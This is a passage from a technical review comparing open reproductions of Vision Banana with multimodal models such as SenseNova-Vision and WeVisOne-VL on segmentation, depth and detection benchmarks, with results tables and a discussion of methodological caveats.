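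One of ProbeGen's results hints at such training. Nano Banana 2 scored 77.0 on RefCOCOg when the prompt only said to segment the target, and 76.7 when the prompt specified black and white. Di and colleagues present this as evidence that the model's success does not depend on careful prompting. But the readout only works if the target is brighter than the background, so the model must usually have made it brighter without being told to. It could have learned this convention from masks on the web or from deliberate training on segmentation, and ProbeGen's results don't show which.

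## Two open attempts to repeat Vision Banana

Outsiders can test Nano Banana Pro with prompts, but they cannot repeat Google's tuning of it because its weights and training data are secret. In November 2026, two independent teams applied the same idea to image generators with public weights, and both called the result Open Vision Banana. Jadon and colleagues' model beat Google's score on Cityscapes but scored well below it on tests that depend on understanding a description. Lin and colleagues' model scored below Vision Banana on every benchmark used for both, and they spent most of their paper finding out why.

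### Two ways to tune a generator

Jadon and colleagues used Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 Klein. The company says the smaller version runs on a consumer graphics card with about 13 gigabytes of memory. Lin and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1.

| | FLUX.2 Klein project (Jadon) | Qwen-Image-2.1 project (Lin) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the image-generating network | 4 or 9 billion | 7 billion |
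| What the team trained | The whole network | A small adapter |
| Public training examples | 2.1 or 3.8 million | 1.1 million |
| Examples processed, counting repeats | 19.2 million | 3.2 million |
| Type of depth | Relative | Metric |

Both teams kept the kind of training that generators already use to learn to make pictures. In the version used by Jadon and colleagues, an autoencoder compresses the correct answer picture into a code z, and the training program mixes this code with random noise ε:

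z_t = (1 − t)·z + t·ε

The value of t is random. At t = 0.3, the mixture is 70% answer and 30% noise. The network receives the mixture, the photograph and the prompt, and learns to predict ε − z, the direction from the answer to the noise. The loss is the average squared error of this prediction. To process a new photograph, the generator starts from pure noise and moves against the predicted direction in 28 steps. Masks, depth maps and ordinary pictures all use the same loss, except that training on the larger dataset skips regions where the true depth or surface direction is unknown.

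The 2.1 million examples exclude the training images of every test benchmark, so the scores count as zero-shot transfer. The larger set adds training images from several of the benchmarks. About 28% of the training samples involve generating, editing or copying images, to preserve the generator's original abilities. This preserved its editing ability, but an automatic score for text-to-image generation fell from 0.81 to 0.78 with the 9-billion-parameter model, and somewhat more with the smaller one.

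The adapter used by Lin and colleagues leaves each large table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two narrow tables, B·A. For example, a W with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns contains 16 million values, while A and B, at the width of 64 the team used, contain 512,000 together. The team used one adapter for all the tasks. They had already changed the underlying network by merging into it two adapters from earlier rounds of tuning.

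The table below gives the main results. The two columns for Qwen-Image-2.1 show the same training run after 17,500 and 100,000 updates.

| Benchmark and measure | Vision Banana | Klein 9B, zero-shot transfer | Klein 9B, with benchmark training | Qwen-Image-2.1, early | Qwen-Image-2.1, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, mIoU | 69.9 | 73.9 | 75.7 | 35.5 | 29.8 |
| RefCOCOg, cIoU | 73.8 | 57.4 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 48.1 |
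| ReasonSeg, gIoU | 79.3 | 67.1 | 68.6 | 43.1 | 33.3 |
| SA-Co/Gold, cgF1 | 47.5 | 37.4 | 39.6 | – | – |
| NYUv2 depth, δ1 | 0.948 (metric) | 0.974 (relative) | 0.990 (relative) | 0.407 (metric) | 0.497 (metric) |

Several of these comparisons are uneven. A language model rewrote the ReasonSeg questions for Vision Banana and Klein but not for Qwen-Image-2.1. Lin and colleagues trained on RefCOCOg's training images, so their score there is not zero-shot transfer. Both teams also looked at benchmark scores when choosing checkpoints (saved versions of the model), which makes their results slightly optimistic.

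### Voting over colour legends

The Klein model often outlined a region well but painted it in the colour of the wrong class. To measure this, Jadon and colleagues relabelled each connected region in the output with the class most common there in the correct labels. This raised the 9-billion-weight model's Cityscapes score from 65.4 to 85.9. The higher score is somewhat generous, because a model that broke the picture into many tiny fragments would also do well. The gap was wider early in training, at 51.1 against 83.6, so the model learned to outline regions before it could reliably colour them.

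Their remedy, legend ensembling, is to run the model on the same photograph several times with different colours in the prompt. Road might be red in the first pass and green in the second. A program converts the colours in each output back into classes, and each pixel gets the class with the most votes, so a mistake that occurs only with certain colours is outvoted. If 12 of 20 passes label a pixel as bus, five as train and three as truck, its final label is bus.

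Voting over 20 passes raised the Cityscapes score from an average of 65.6 to 73.9. The IoU for trains, a rare class, improved by 34 points. After relabelling with the correct classes, however, the score was no higher than before the vote, so voting had mainly corrected the colours, not the outlines. Unlike the best-of-ten selection for Veo 3, voting does not use the correct answers, so a user could apply it to new photographs.

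The open model's score is still not fully comparable with Vision Banana's 69.9. In a single pass, the open model is about four points behind, and voting might improve Vision Banana too. Voting also takes 20 times as much computation per answer. The open model's training data probably also helped. More than a fifth of the semantic segmentation examples came from other road-scene datasets, and at least two of these, BDD100K and ACDC, include the 19 classes used in Cityscapes.

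Voting helped more on COCO-Object, where the prompt has to cover 80 classes. With 90 passes, the score rose from 38.7 to 53.0. A single pass scored 62.2 when the language model Qwen3-VL first listed the classes it could see and the prompt named only those. Much of the generator's difficulty therefore came from the long list of colours, although Qwen3-VL did part of the recognition in this setup.

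The votes also provide a measure of confidence, which generated pictures normally lack. In a test with 30 passes, the pixels with less than 90% agreement made up 6.3% of the labelled area but contained 58% of the errors. A person could check just those areas.

Random colours were also essential in training. A model trained with one fixed colour per class scored 53.9 with those colours but 7.1 with new ones, because it had memorised the colours and ignored the prompt. A model trained with random colours scored 51.0 with colour assignments it had not seen.

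### The right shape at the wrong distance

Lin and colleagues used Vision Banana's colour code for metric depth. Their model usually got the shape of a room right but its size wrong. If every distance is 50% too large, for example, multiplying the whole depth map by two thirds corrects them all.

The researchers made this kind of correction by matching the median predicted distance in each image to the true median. On NYUv2, δ1 stayed between 0.89 and 0.93 with the correction throughout both long training runs, and moved between 0.11 and 0.50 without it. On ETH3D, the final model scored 0.974 with the correction and 0.225 without it. The model learned relative distances early in training, but it never became reliable at judging how far away the whole scene was.

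The team suggests that the training loss does too little to discourage this error, because a wrong scale shifts the colours smoothly across the whole picture, but they did not test this explanation. The model was painting the colours of a clearly nearer or farther room. Small colour errors can't be the cause, because at 3 metres the estimate fails the δ1 test only when the colour is off by more than 100 steps on a 255-step channel.

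The scale also depended on the starting noise. Lin and colleagues processed each photograph ten times with an earlier version of the model. They divided each depth map by its median, took the median at every pixel to get the shape, and multiplied that by a typical scale from the ten maps. This raised δ1 on NYUv2 from 0.348 to 0.516 without using the correct depths. On DIODE's indoor scenes, the average relative error fell from 687 times the true distance to 0.38 times. A few maps had placed an entire room extremely far away, which is possible because the last colours in the code represent distances approaching infinity.

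Jadon and colleagues avoided the scale problem by predicting only relative depth. For each image, they used a scale and a shift to fit the predictions to the correct distances, so their 0.974 on NYUv2 does not show that their model is better than Vision Banana, which scored 0.948 without fitting. They also trained a version with Vision Banana's metric code and found almost the same error as with a grey scale (6.2% against 6.1%). But they fitted that output to the correct distances too, so the test shows only that the code can represent shapes. Neither project has reproduced Vision Banana's metric depth.

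### How tasks interfere with one another

In the main run by Lin and colleagues, depth estimation improved while segmentation got worse. Between 10,000 and 100,000 updates, depth accuracy (δ1) on NYUv2 rose from 0.111 to 0.485, while the Cityscapes score fell from 36.2 to 29.3 and the ReasonSeg score from 41.4 to 33.3. The highest Cityscapes score, 38.6, came before this run began. The researchers conclude that the tasks compete for the shared adapter.

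They tested this with shorter runs of 10,000 updates, all starting from the same earlier checkpoint. In the "mixed tasks" runs, depth and the three kinds of segmentation each made up 22.5% of the training, and image editing made up the remaining 10%.

| Training | NYUv2, metric δ1 | Cityscapes, mIoU | RefCOCOg, cIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 0.134 | 34.2 | 49.8 |
| 75% depth | 0.348 | 34.6 | 42.4 |
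| Segmentation only | 0.050 | 26.4 | 51.9 |
| Mixed tasks, adapter | 0.169 | 35.4 | 48.9 |
| Mixed tasks, all weights | 0.222 | 36.2 | 24.1 |

Depth and referring segmentation did compete in these runs. Cityscapes fits that explanation less well. Its score was lowest when the model trained on segmentation alone, so competition with depth can't have caused that drop.

A mismatch between the training prompts and the test is a more likely cause. COCONut, one of the main segmentation sources in this project, contributed prompts with at most 12 classes and left everything else black, whereas the Cityscapes prompt lists 19 classes. Jadon and colleagues trained a model only on random subsets of classes, and it scored 66.5 when prompted for a subset but 36.0 when prompted for all 19. Their final recipe therefore also includes prompts that list every class in the picture.

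The choice of colours may have made the results worse. Lin and colleagues tested with the official Cityscapes colours, in which a bus is (0, 60, 100) and a train is (0, 80, 100). These differ by only 20 units in the green channel, so an error of just over 10 units can cause a bus to be labelled as a train. Jadon and colleagues took their colours from a palette chosen to keep them far apart.

A shared adapter can also improve several tasks at once. When Lin and colleagues trained a new adapter on the untuned Qwen-Image-2.1, with extra weight on referring segmentation, scores rose on all six benchmarks. The score on Cityscapes rose from 21.5 to 36.8 and on RefCOCOg from 37.6 to 54.7, but δ1 for metric depth on NYUv2 rose only from 0.072 to 0.099.

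The team also tried to combine the strengths of different checkpoints by averaging their adapters. The averages mostly scored between the original checkpoints, and slightly above them on Cityscapes, but none matched the early checkpoint on every benchmark.

Interference also occurs without adapters. When Jadon and colleagues added benchmark training data to the fully tuned 9-billion-weight model, its relative depth accuracy (δ1) rose from 0.974 to 0.990 on NYUv2 but fell from 0.953 to 0.832 on KITTI's driving scenes. They made other changes at the same time, so the new images may not be the only reason.

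The two teams disagree about full tuning, which means training all the weights. In the table above, it halved the RefCOCOg score, and Lin and colleagues infer that an adapter protects abilities the generator already has. Jadon and colleagues found that full tuning was better for segmentation. After 100,000 updates, it scored 65.8 on Cityscapes, compared with 57.7 for the best adapter. Adapters were about as good for depth and surface normals. The full-tuning run by Lin and colleagues may have been too short. Its RefCOCOg score had dropped to 11.2 after 4,000 updates but had recovered to 24.1 when training stopped at 10,000.

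### Why the training loss gave no warning

Lin and colleagues found that, in their two long runs, checkpoints with lower loss on examples held back from training tended to score worse on Cityscapes. The rank correlation between the reduction in loss and the Cityscapes score was −0.88 in one run and −0.89 in the other, where −1 would mean that a checkpoint with lower loss always had a lower score. Keeping the checkpoint with the lowest loss, as developers often do, would therefore have misled the team.

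The loss compares compressed codes of whole pictures and is averaged over all tasks, while mIoU gives every class the same weight. If the model paints a few distant traffic signs in the wrong colour, the loss hardly changes, but the IoU for traffic signs may fall sharply.

The correlations are less dramatic than they look, because the researchers saved a checkpoint each time the loss reached a new low. The loss therefore fell steadily by design, and any score that declined over time would show a strong negative correlation. The loss did not reveal the decline, but nothing suggests that it was the cause. Jadon and colleagues trained with nearly the same loss, and their single-pass Cityscapes score rose from 51.1 to 68.1 during training. Lin and colleagues' practical recommendation is still sound. They suggest converting the generated pictures into masks and distances, and choosing a checkpoint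 by its scores on a separate set of images.

### What the base generator contributes

Gabeur and colleagues argued that tuning mainly taught Nano Banana Pro to present what it already knew. ReasonSeg offers the best test of this claim, because scores are available for both Google's generator and Klein before tuning. All figures are gIoU:

| Model | Original questions | Rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|
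| Klein 4B, untuned | 18.5 | 24.1 |
| Klein 4B, tuned (zero-shot transfer) | 41.2 | 67.9 |
| Klein 4B, tuned with benchmark training | 51.2 | 74.6 |
| Nano Banana Pro, untuned | 70.2 | – |
| Vision Banana | – | 79.3 |

The score for untuned Nano Banana Pro comes from ProbeGen's sample of 500 questions, so only large differences from the other rows are meaningful. Tuning added almost 44 points to Klein's score on rewritten questions. Untuned Nano Banana Pro scored 70.2 on the original questions, so it did as well as Klein did after millions of training examples and with help from a language model. Tuning and rewriting together can account for only about nine points beyond that 70.2.

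The pattern is similar on RefCOCOg, where Di and colleagues measured a cIoU of 67.1 for untuned Nano Banana Pro, about ten points above the tuned 9-billion-weight Klein. So on tasks that require understanding a description, most of Vision Banana's lead over the open models comes from its base generator.

Size alone does not explain this advantage. The larger Klein has more than twice as many weights as the smaller one, but their scores after tuning were close, at 57.4 and 57.0 on RefCOCOg and 67.1 and 67.9 on ReasonSeg. In ProbeGen, untuned open generators with 20 and 32 billion weights also scored below 26 on ReasonSeg. Nano Banana Pro may handle language better, or it may already have been trained on segmentation, which ProbeGen could not rule out.

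It is harder to say what tuning added to Klein, because the untuned model may have recognised more than its pictures showed. Jadon and colleagues froze its network and used the internal features to match corresponding parts of different objects. The untuned 4-billion-weight model scored 57.8, slightly above DINOv3's 56.1 in the same test, so it already had some useful knowledge. Tuning raised its score only to 59.4.

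But tuning changed more than the output format. The share of photographs in which the frozen features could locate an object rose from 39.3% to 47.6%, and the score for matching points between two views of a room rose from 27.6 to 40.7. In shorter runs, training only the last four of the 9-billion-weight model's later processing blocks gave a Cityscapes score of 4.5, compared with 26.0 for training the whole network. If the model had only needed to learn how to colour its answers, changing the final layers might have been enough, although following a colour legend in the prompt may also require changes earlier in the network.

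### Why the two projects scored differently

The difference in base generators probably doesn't explain why Jadon and colleagues got better results. Before any tuning, Qwen-Image-2.1 scored 25.4 on a set of 200 original ReasonSeg questions, compared with 18.5 for FLUX.2 Klein. An earlier Qwen editor also did better than Klein when the Marigold V2 team tuned several generators for depth estimation in the same way. A more direct test would have been for either Open Vision Banana project to apply its recipe to the other's generator, but neither did.

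The adapter and the amount of training explain only part of the difference. Jadon and colleagues trained an adapter as wide as the one Lin and colleagues used, on the same number of examples (3.2 million, over 50,000 updates). It scored 53.5 on Cityscapes in a single pass, while the two Qwen checkpoints scored 35.5 and 29.8. The rest of the gap most likely comes from the training images, the prompts and the colours.

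Elsewhere, the projects differ less than their headline scores do. On the original ReasonSeg questions, the early Qwen checkpoint scored 43.1 and the zero-shot Klein 4B scored 41.2, so the large gap in the first results table comes mostly from rewriting the questions. On depth estimation, Lin and colleagues attempted the harder task. After a program corrected the scale, their final model reached a δ1 of 0.974 on ETH3D, compared with 0.982 for Klein 9B after its more flexible fit.

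## Answers written as text and images: SenseNova-Vision

Images work well for masks and depth maps but poorly for lists of boxes. InstructCV, for example, needed a program to recover the boxes it had drawn. A model can instead write the corners of each box as numbers, as multimodal language models do. The Chinese company SenseTime developed SenseNova-Vision with university partners and presented it in July 2026. The model combines the two approaches, using one set of weights to produce text, images or both, depending on the task.

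### Boxes as a sequence of numbers

In *Vision as Unified Multimodal Generation*, the SenseNova-Vision paper, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to Pix2Seq (2022), which treated object detection as a language task and generated boxes as a sequence. Unified-IO (also 2022) put many kinds of input and output into one shared vocabulary of tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes. Florence-2 (2024) trained a model on a wide range of vision tasks at a larger scale and used a prompt to select the task. Han and colleagues consider these formats awkward for masks and depth maps, which need a value for every pixel.

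A common code for boxes divides the width and height of the picture into 1,000 steps each. If the left edge of a car is 731 pixels from the left side of a picture 1,920 pixels wide, the model writes 1,000 × 731/1,920 ≈ 381, and a program converts 381 back to 731.5 pixels. One step is 1.92 pixels wide, so rounding alone moves the edge by less than 1 pixel. That hardly matters for a car, but if the picture is 1,080 pixels high and a distant pedestrian measures 10 by 20 pixels, rounding can lower the IoU of a perfect box to about 0.80.

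The model and the program also have to use the same coordinate scale. *PointerBench* (2026) tests how accurately models can point at small items on a computer screen. Claude Fable 5 succeeded 83.2% of the time, while Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen3.8 Max scored about 3%, mainly because they did not use the required coordinate system. If a model writes 500 to mean the middle of a screen 1,920 pixels wide and the program reads it as pixels, the click lands about a quarter of the way across. We therefore can't tell much from a 3% score about whether the model had found the target.

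### What a written list costs

SAM 3 and YOLO26 process all their candidate objects in parallel. A language model writes one box after another, and each new number depends on what it has already written. The objects in a picture have no natural order, so the training data must impose one. The model also has to determine when the list is complete. It misses objects if it stops too early, and it may repeat objects if it doesn't keep track of which ones it has already listed.

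Liang, Pan and colleagues (2026) dealt with this when training a model for Tencent, described in *WeVisOne-VL*. The model tended to repeat itself endlessly when early training included pictures with hundreds of boxes, so they started mainly with pictures that had at most 50 boxes per class and later raised the limit to 500 per answer. In one of their examples, Rex-Omni, an earlier model that writes coordinates, gave a count of 537 when the right answer was 42.

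Ordinary training scores each token separately, so it does not directly measure the quality of the whole list. Liang and colleagues added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates complete lists and training favours those with a higher reward:

r = 2 Σ IoU³ / (N_true + N_predicted)

The sum covers predicted boxes that match a real object, with at most one match per object. Suppose a picture has ten objects and the model writes ten matching boxes, each with an IoU of 0.9. The reward is 0.73. It falls to 0.66 if the model repeats two of the boxes, and to 0.65 if the model leaves out two objects. Cubing the IoU makes accurate edges count for more.

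A written list also usually lacks confidence scores, which average precision (AP) requires. Suppose there are 100 objects and a model returns 80 correct boxes and 20 false ones. If it gives the false boxes the lowest confidence, its AP is about 0.80. If it can't rank them, the same boxes in random order give an AP of about 0.64. Liang et al. and Han et al. therefore mostly use F1, which is 0.80 in both cases, and average it over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

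### One model, three kinds of answer

Han and colleagues started from Bagel, an open model that generates both text and images. In ProbeGen, Bagel failed at segmentation, depth and counting when it was given only a prompt and had to answer with an image. It was much better at writing bounding boxes as text, with an F1 of 50.2 on COCO, so it could find objects even though it failed at the image tasks.

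The table shows how SenseNova-Vision answers each type of request:

| Answer | Tasks | What the model produces |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Detection, pointing, body joints, reading text, page layout, screen elements | Names or transcriptions, with coordinates |
| Text | Camera position | Numbers for rotation, direction and scale |
| Image | Mask of one described or selected object | Two fixed colours |
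| Image | Depth | Grey values for inverse depth |
| Image | Surface normals and 3D point maps | Three colour channels for three components |
| Text, then image | Semantic and panoptic segmentation | A list of regions and colours, then the coloured mask |

SenseNova-Vision can combine text and an image in one answer, so it can write a legend before it draws the mask. The legend lists which colour belongs to which region, which Vision Banana left its readout program to determine.

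SenseNova-Vision adds no task heads to Bagel. It learns text by predicting the next token, and images by the same kind of noise removal as the Open Vision Banana models. The team trained nearly all the weights for 50,000 steps and mixed in general questions and image-generation examples to preserve Bagel's other abilities. This worked only partly, since the image-generation score on GenEval rose from 0.82 to 0.85 but the score on MMVP, a test of questions about pictures, fell from 83.3 to 79.0.

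The training data come from public image collections, whose labels the team converted into instructions and answers. The team also released 50 million examples whose labels it had generated or corrected. Specialised models supplied some of these labels. MoGe-2, a geometry model, provided depth and surface normals, and the team used Rex-Omni's data pipeline for some of the detection and text-reading labels.

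Some of the training datasets overlap with the test benchmarks. For these, the researchers kept the official training and test splits and excluded the test images from training. The scores on those benchmarks therefore do not measure zero-shot transfer.

### Detection results

The table gives the mean F1 for locating objects with bounding boxes. LVIS has many rare classes, Dense200 has crowded pictures, and VisDrone has small objects filmed from drones. The last row comes from Liang and colleagues, and the other rows come from Han and colleagues.

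| Model | COCO | LVIS | Dense200 | VisDrone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO-T, a specialised detector | 56.6 | 38.8 | 33.1 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.3 | 43.2 | 27.5 | 26.8 |
| Bagel | 50.2 | 46.8 | 42.4 | 23.0 |
| Rex-Omni | 52.9 | 46.9 | 58.3 | 35.8 |
| LocateAnything | 54.7 | 50.7 | 58.7 | 39.9 |
| SenseNova-Vision | 56.6 | 54.8 | 66.8 | 43.3 |
| WeVisOne-VL-4B | 57.1 | 55.3 | 71.3 | 44.7 |

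The two papers give matching scores for Grounding DINO-T, Rex-Omni and LocateAnything, so the last two rows are probably comparable. Results for ordinary language models depend more on the settings. Liang and colleagues measured 18.0 for Qwen3.5-9B on Dense200, while Han and colleagues measured 27.5.

SenseNova-Vision improved on Bagel by only 6 points on COCO but by 24 on Dense200 and 20 on VisDrone. The further training helped most with crowded scenes and small objects, which require long lists and exact coordinates. Dense detection was also the slowest task to learn. Depth and surface normals were the fastest, probably because their answers line up with the input picture and resemble ordinary image editing.

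Grounding DINO-T is a weak substitute for specialised detectors as a group, since neither paper compares its model with SAM 3 or the YOLO26 family on these tests. Han and colleagues do report an AP of 53.7 for SenseNova-Vision on COCO, a few points below SAM 3 and the largest YOLO26, although AP is a poor measure for models that write their detections as a list.

The models also differ in precision, which the average doesn't show. On COCO, WeVisOne-VL-4B scored 74.0 and Grounding DINO-T 69.8 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, but at 0.95 WeVisOne-VL-4B scored 19.5 and Grounding DINO-T 23.0. The language model was better at finding and naming objects, but the detector drew more boxes that fitted almost exactly, which matters if a machine has to measure the object or cut it out.

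SenseNova-Vision's results are more mixed on other tasks with written answers. Of the models compared, it was the best at locating text in ICDAR15's street photographs, scoring 49.5 to Rex-Omni's second-place 28.1. But it scored lower than Qwen3.5-9B at finding the right button or menu on a screen (85.9 to 92.2).

### Masks and geometry

On tasks whose answers include images, Han and colleagues compared SenseNova-Vision with models built for segmentation or 3D geometry. Lower scores are better on the two error measures.

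| Task and measure | SenseNova-Vision | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Panoptic segmentation, panoptic quality | 48.8 | 55.9 (PSALM) |
| Referring segmentation on RefCOCOg, cIoU | 80.3 | 83.8 (X-SAM) |
| Reasoning segmentation on ReasonSeg's test set, gIoU | 60.7 | 57.8 (X-SAM) |
| Mask of an object marked with a point, mIoU | 60.9 | 65.4 (X-SAM) |
| Mask of an object marked with a box, mIoU | 73.9 | 70.0 (X-SAM) |
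| Relative depth on KITTI, AbsRel | 5.9% | 5.5% (MoGe-2) |
| Surface normals on NYUv2, mean error | 14.4° | 14.7° (MoGe-2) |
| Camera position on CO3Dv2, accuracy score | 80.1 | 91.8 (Depth Anything 3) |

SenseNova-Vision's lead on ReasonSeg is due more to the choice of rivals than to the model's own ability. SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and the untuned Nano Banana Pro both scored above 70 on this benchmark. SenseNova-Vision clearly loses on panoptic segmentation and on estimating camera positions, which requires comparing several photographs.

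SenseNova-Vision's strongest results are on depth and surface normals. It had a lower average depth error than Lotus-2 on all five shared datasets, using the same weights as for its other tasks. MoGe-2, a specialised model, was still more accurate on four of the five, though SenseNova-Vision came close. MoGe-2 also made some of the training labels, so SenseNova-Vision was partly learning to imitate it.

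SenseNova-Vision also scored higher than Vision Banana on several tests, including Cityscapes (71.2 to 69.9) and RefCOCOg (80.3 to 73.8). But Vision Banana's scores are for zero-shot transfer, so the two models' results aren't directly comparable. The depth scores are even less comparable, because SenseNova-Vision's are for relative depth and Vision Banana's are for metric depth. Vision Banana scored higher on ReasonSeg (79.3 to 63.2), but with questions that Gemini had rewritten.

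A single model can combine skills it learned from different labels. SenseNova-Vision learned to write coordinates for detection and to draw masks for described objects. When a prompt gave a point's coordinates in words, a format missing from its segmentation training, it drew a mask of the object at that point. It could also draw a mask of the word "coke", though it had only learned to locate and read text.

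Han and colleagues show this mostly with selected pictures, from which readers can't tell how often it works. In one aerial photograph with 46 labelled vehicles, the segmentation model X-SAM outlined 33 objects and SenseNova-Vision outlined 65. SenseNova-Vision's 19 extra outlines could be vehicles that the annotators missed, false detections or single vehicles split in two.

### A small mask decoder in WeVisOne-VL

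WeVisOne-VL, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, produces masks in a different way. It adapts the language model Qwen3-VL and comes in versions with about 2 and 4 billion weights. It writes each box as four numbers, followed by a special token for the object. A decoder with only 9.6 million weights then draws the mask from that token's internal features and the image features. The decoder is a task head, but a single language model determines which objects it outlines.

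The 4-billion-parameter version scored 66.8 gIoU on ReasonSeg's test set, compared with 60.7 for SenseNova-Vision. This suggests that understanding an indirect request doesn't require drawing the mask as a picture. The same version scored 77.7 cIoU on RefCOCOg's validation images.

Training raised the score on crowded scenes in Dense200 from 15.2 for the original Qwen3-VL-4B to 71.3 for WeVisOne-VL-4B. Specialised models contributed to this result, as they did to SenseNova-Vision's. SAM 3 and Tencent's detector proposed boxes for the training pictures, Qwen3-VL checked the boxes, and SAM 2 turned them into masks.

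COCO and LVIS count as zero-shot tests for WeVisOne-VL, but VisDrone, RefCOCO and RefCOCOg do not, because the model's training mixture included their training data. Even the COCO result needs some care, because the model was trained on pictures from the same source through the RefCOCO datasets, which consist of COCO photographs with other labels.

WeVisOne-VL also learned to answer "none" when the requested object is absent. On a version of RefCOCOg in which no object fits the description, the larger model returned no box for 67.4% of the queries, compared with 15.2% for Qwen3.5-9B and less than 1% for Rex-Omni and LocateAnything.

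### From GPT-4o to Gemini 4

SenseNova-Vision and WeVisOne-VL were trained extensively for vision tasks, but most people use general models such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which could not locate objects well until recently. In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) tested the general models of the time on standard tasks. Many could not write usable box coordinates, so the researchers broke each task into questions the models could answer. For detection, they divided the picture into a grid, asked which cells contained part of the object, discarded the others and repeated this on what remained.

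GPT-4o scored an AP of 31.9 on COCO pictures with only one object of each class. The specialised detector Co-DETR scored 80.2, or 51.5 when the researchers restricted it to the same grid. For semantic segmentation, GPT-4o named small regions that an ordinary program had cut out by colour and texture. It scored 44.9 mIoU, compared with 65.5 for the specialised model OneFormer. So the method lowered GPT-4o's accuracy somewhat, but GPT-4o was also worse than the specialised models at recognising and locating things.

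The newest models write boxes directly and far more accurately. In November 2026, Hodan, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *BOP-Refer*, tested 17 of them on 1,400 photographs of household objects and industrial parts. Each query described one or more objects, and the boxes had to include any hidden parts. These are the AP scores for successive models:

| Family | Earlier model | Later model | Best model tested |
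|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.1 Pro: 61.0 | 3.8 Flash: 61.9 | 4 Carbon: 72.6 |
| Claude | Opus 4.6: 1.3 | Opus 4.7: 18.8 | Opus 5.5: 69.0 |
| GPT | GPT-5.4: 4.6 | GPT-5.5: 25.2 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 65.8 |
| Qwen, open weights | Qwen3-VL: 44.5 | Qwen3.6: 45.6 | Qwen3.8 Flash Next: 56.9 |

Hodan and colleagues conclude that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously paid little attention to bounding boxes and have now made them a priority. The steep rise also suggests that the older models lacked training in writing coordinates more than they lacked the ability to recognise objects. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, Claude Opus 5.5 already scored 91.1.

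The study tests no specialised detector on 2D boxes, so it does not show whether general models have caught up with specialised ones. In the study, SAM 3 found nothing for 656 of the 1,400 queries, although many were longer descriptions than the short noun phrases it was built for.

Boxes in three dimensions were much harder. Gemini 4 Carbon's AP fell to 12.4, even though the scoring was more lenient. It still beat two specialised 3D systems, which scored 1.6 and 1.0, and a combination of Gemini's 2D boxes, SAM 3's masks and a depth model, which scored 7.3. The models usually got the direction right but not the distance, where the typical error was between 7% and 18%. When the researchers added the true distance to the query, Gemini's score rose to 58.7. Lin and colleagues' version of Vision Banana had the same weakness.

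### Masks drawn by a program

A language model can also produce a mask by writing a program that draws it. *MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 54 tasks, including segmentation, edge detection and tracking. The model could look at the picture, zoom in and check its drawing against the original. But the program had no access to the picture, so it could not run an edge detector or SAM on it. The model had to judge where each outline ran and write down its shape.

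Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.2 out of 100 overall, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 60.2, and Qwen3.8-Max scored 37.8. On the group of tasks closest to segmentation, Gemini scored 80.5, Claude 73.5 and GPT 60.9. In one microscope picture, these three models traced all 11 glands, while Qwen drew 12 straight strips. All ten models in the study were better at recognising what was in a picture than at outlining it exactly.

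These scores are rough, because 49 of the tasks have only one test example and each model was run once per task. Most of the images are also computer-generated. Gemini averaged 40.8 on the 14 tasks with real images and 73.8 on the rest, while Claude averaged 25.4 and 72.4. The real-image tasks differ in other ways too, but they are the better guide to practical use.

A specialised network for segmenting blood vessels in the retina scored 97.5 on its task, and the best general model scored 18.8. Vessels are thin and branch many times, which makes them hard to describe as a list of shapes. RAFT, a specialised model for tracking how pixels move between two frames, led by only 60.3 to 57.4. Specialised methods did badly on some other tasks, such as drawing a floor plan from a photograph, but many of these methods were built for different tasks.

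### Detection in unusual images

Everyday photographs are the easiest case for a model trained on the web. *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) collects 100 detection datasets from fields such as medicine, farming and manufacturing, including X-rays and thermal images. Many class names are scientific terms, abbreviations, or words whose meaning depends on context, such as "block", which in volleyball is a move by a player.

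Specialised detectors that accept text prompts consistently beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL on this collection. The researchers suggest that the general models lost points because they gave no confidence scores and sometimes returned overlapping boxes. If so, part of the gap came from the output format. But the specialised detectors did badly too. Grounding DINO scored 16 AP on this collection and 49.2 on an easier one from the same website. On difficult medical datasets, both Grounding DINO and Qwen2.5-VL scored below 2.

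Fine-tuning on a few labelled examples helped more than adding examples or written explanations to the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro got worse when given the instructions a human annotator would use. The best few-shot system was a fine-tuned Grounding DINO, so broad pretraining for detection was a better starting point than a general language model or a small YOLO detector.

These results predate the jump in the *BOP-Refer* table, and newer general models handle at least some unusual objects well. On that study's three industrial datasets, Gemini 4 Carbon scored between 68.5 and 72.8, about the same as its overall average. The open Qwen3.8 Flash Next scored between 45.0 and 65.7. However, these datasets contain ordinary colour or grey photographs of machine parts, which differ less from web images than X-rays do.

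Specialised models can fail completely outside their training data. *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding* (2026) tested SAM 3 on two sets of microscope images, one of living cells and one of cell nuclei, and the model scored zero on both. It rejected every mask because it rated the requested object as too unlikely to be present. Training a small part of SAM 3 on 20 labelled images raised its F1 on the nuclei to 71.8 but left its score on living cells at zero.

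## Speed, cost and coding agents that build specialised models

Whether general models replace task-specific ones also depends on their speed and cost. Di and colleagues measured speed and memory use on a single Nvidia H800, a data-centre graphics processor. They gave each model one image at a time, with the longer side measuring 1,024 pixels.

| Model | Task | Images per minute | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
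| Depth Anything V2 | Depth | 828 | 3.5 |
| Marigold | Depth | 226 | 10 |
| Lotus-2 | Depth | 25 | 34 |
| Qwen-Edit-2511 | Depth | 1.5 | 62 |
| CountGD++ | Counting | 471 | 4.1 |
| SAMTok | Segmentation | 54 | 19 |
| SAM 3 + Qwen3-VL-8B | Segmentation | 2.6 | 29 |
| Flux.2-dev | Segmentation | 1.2 | 39 |

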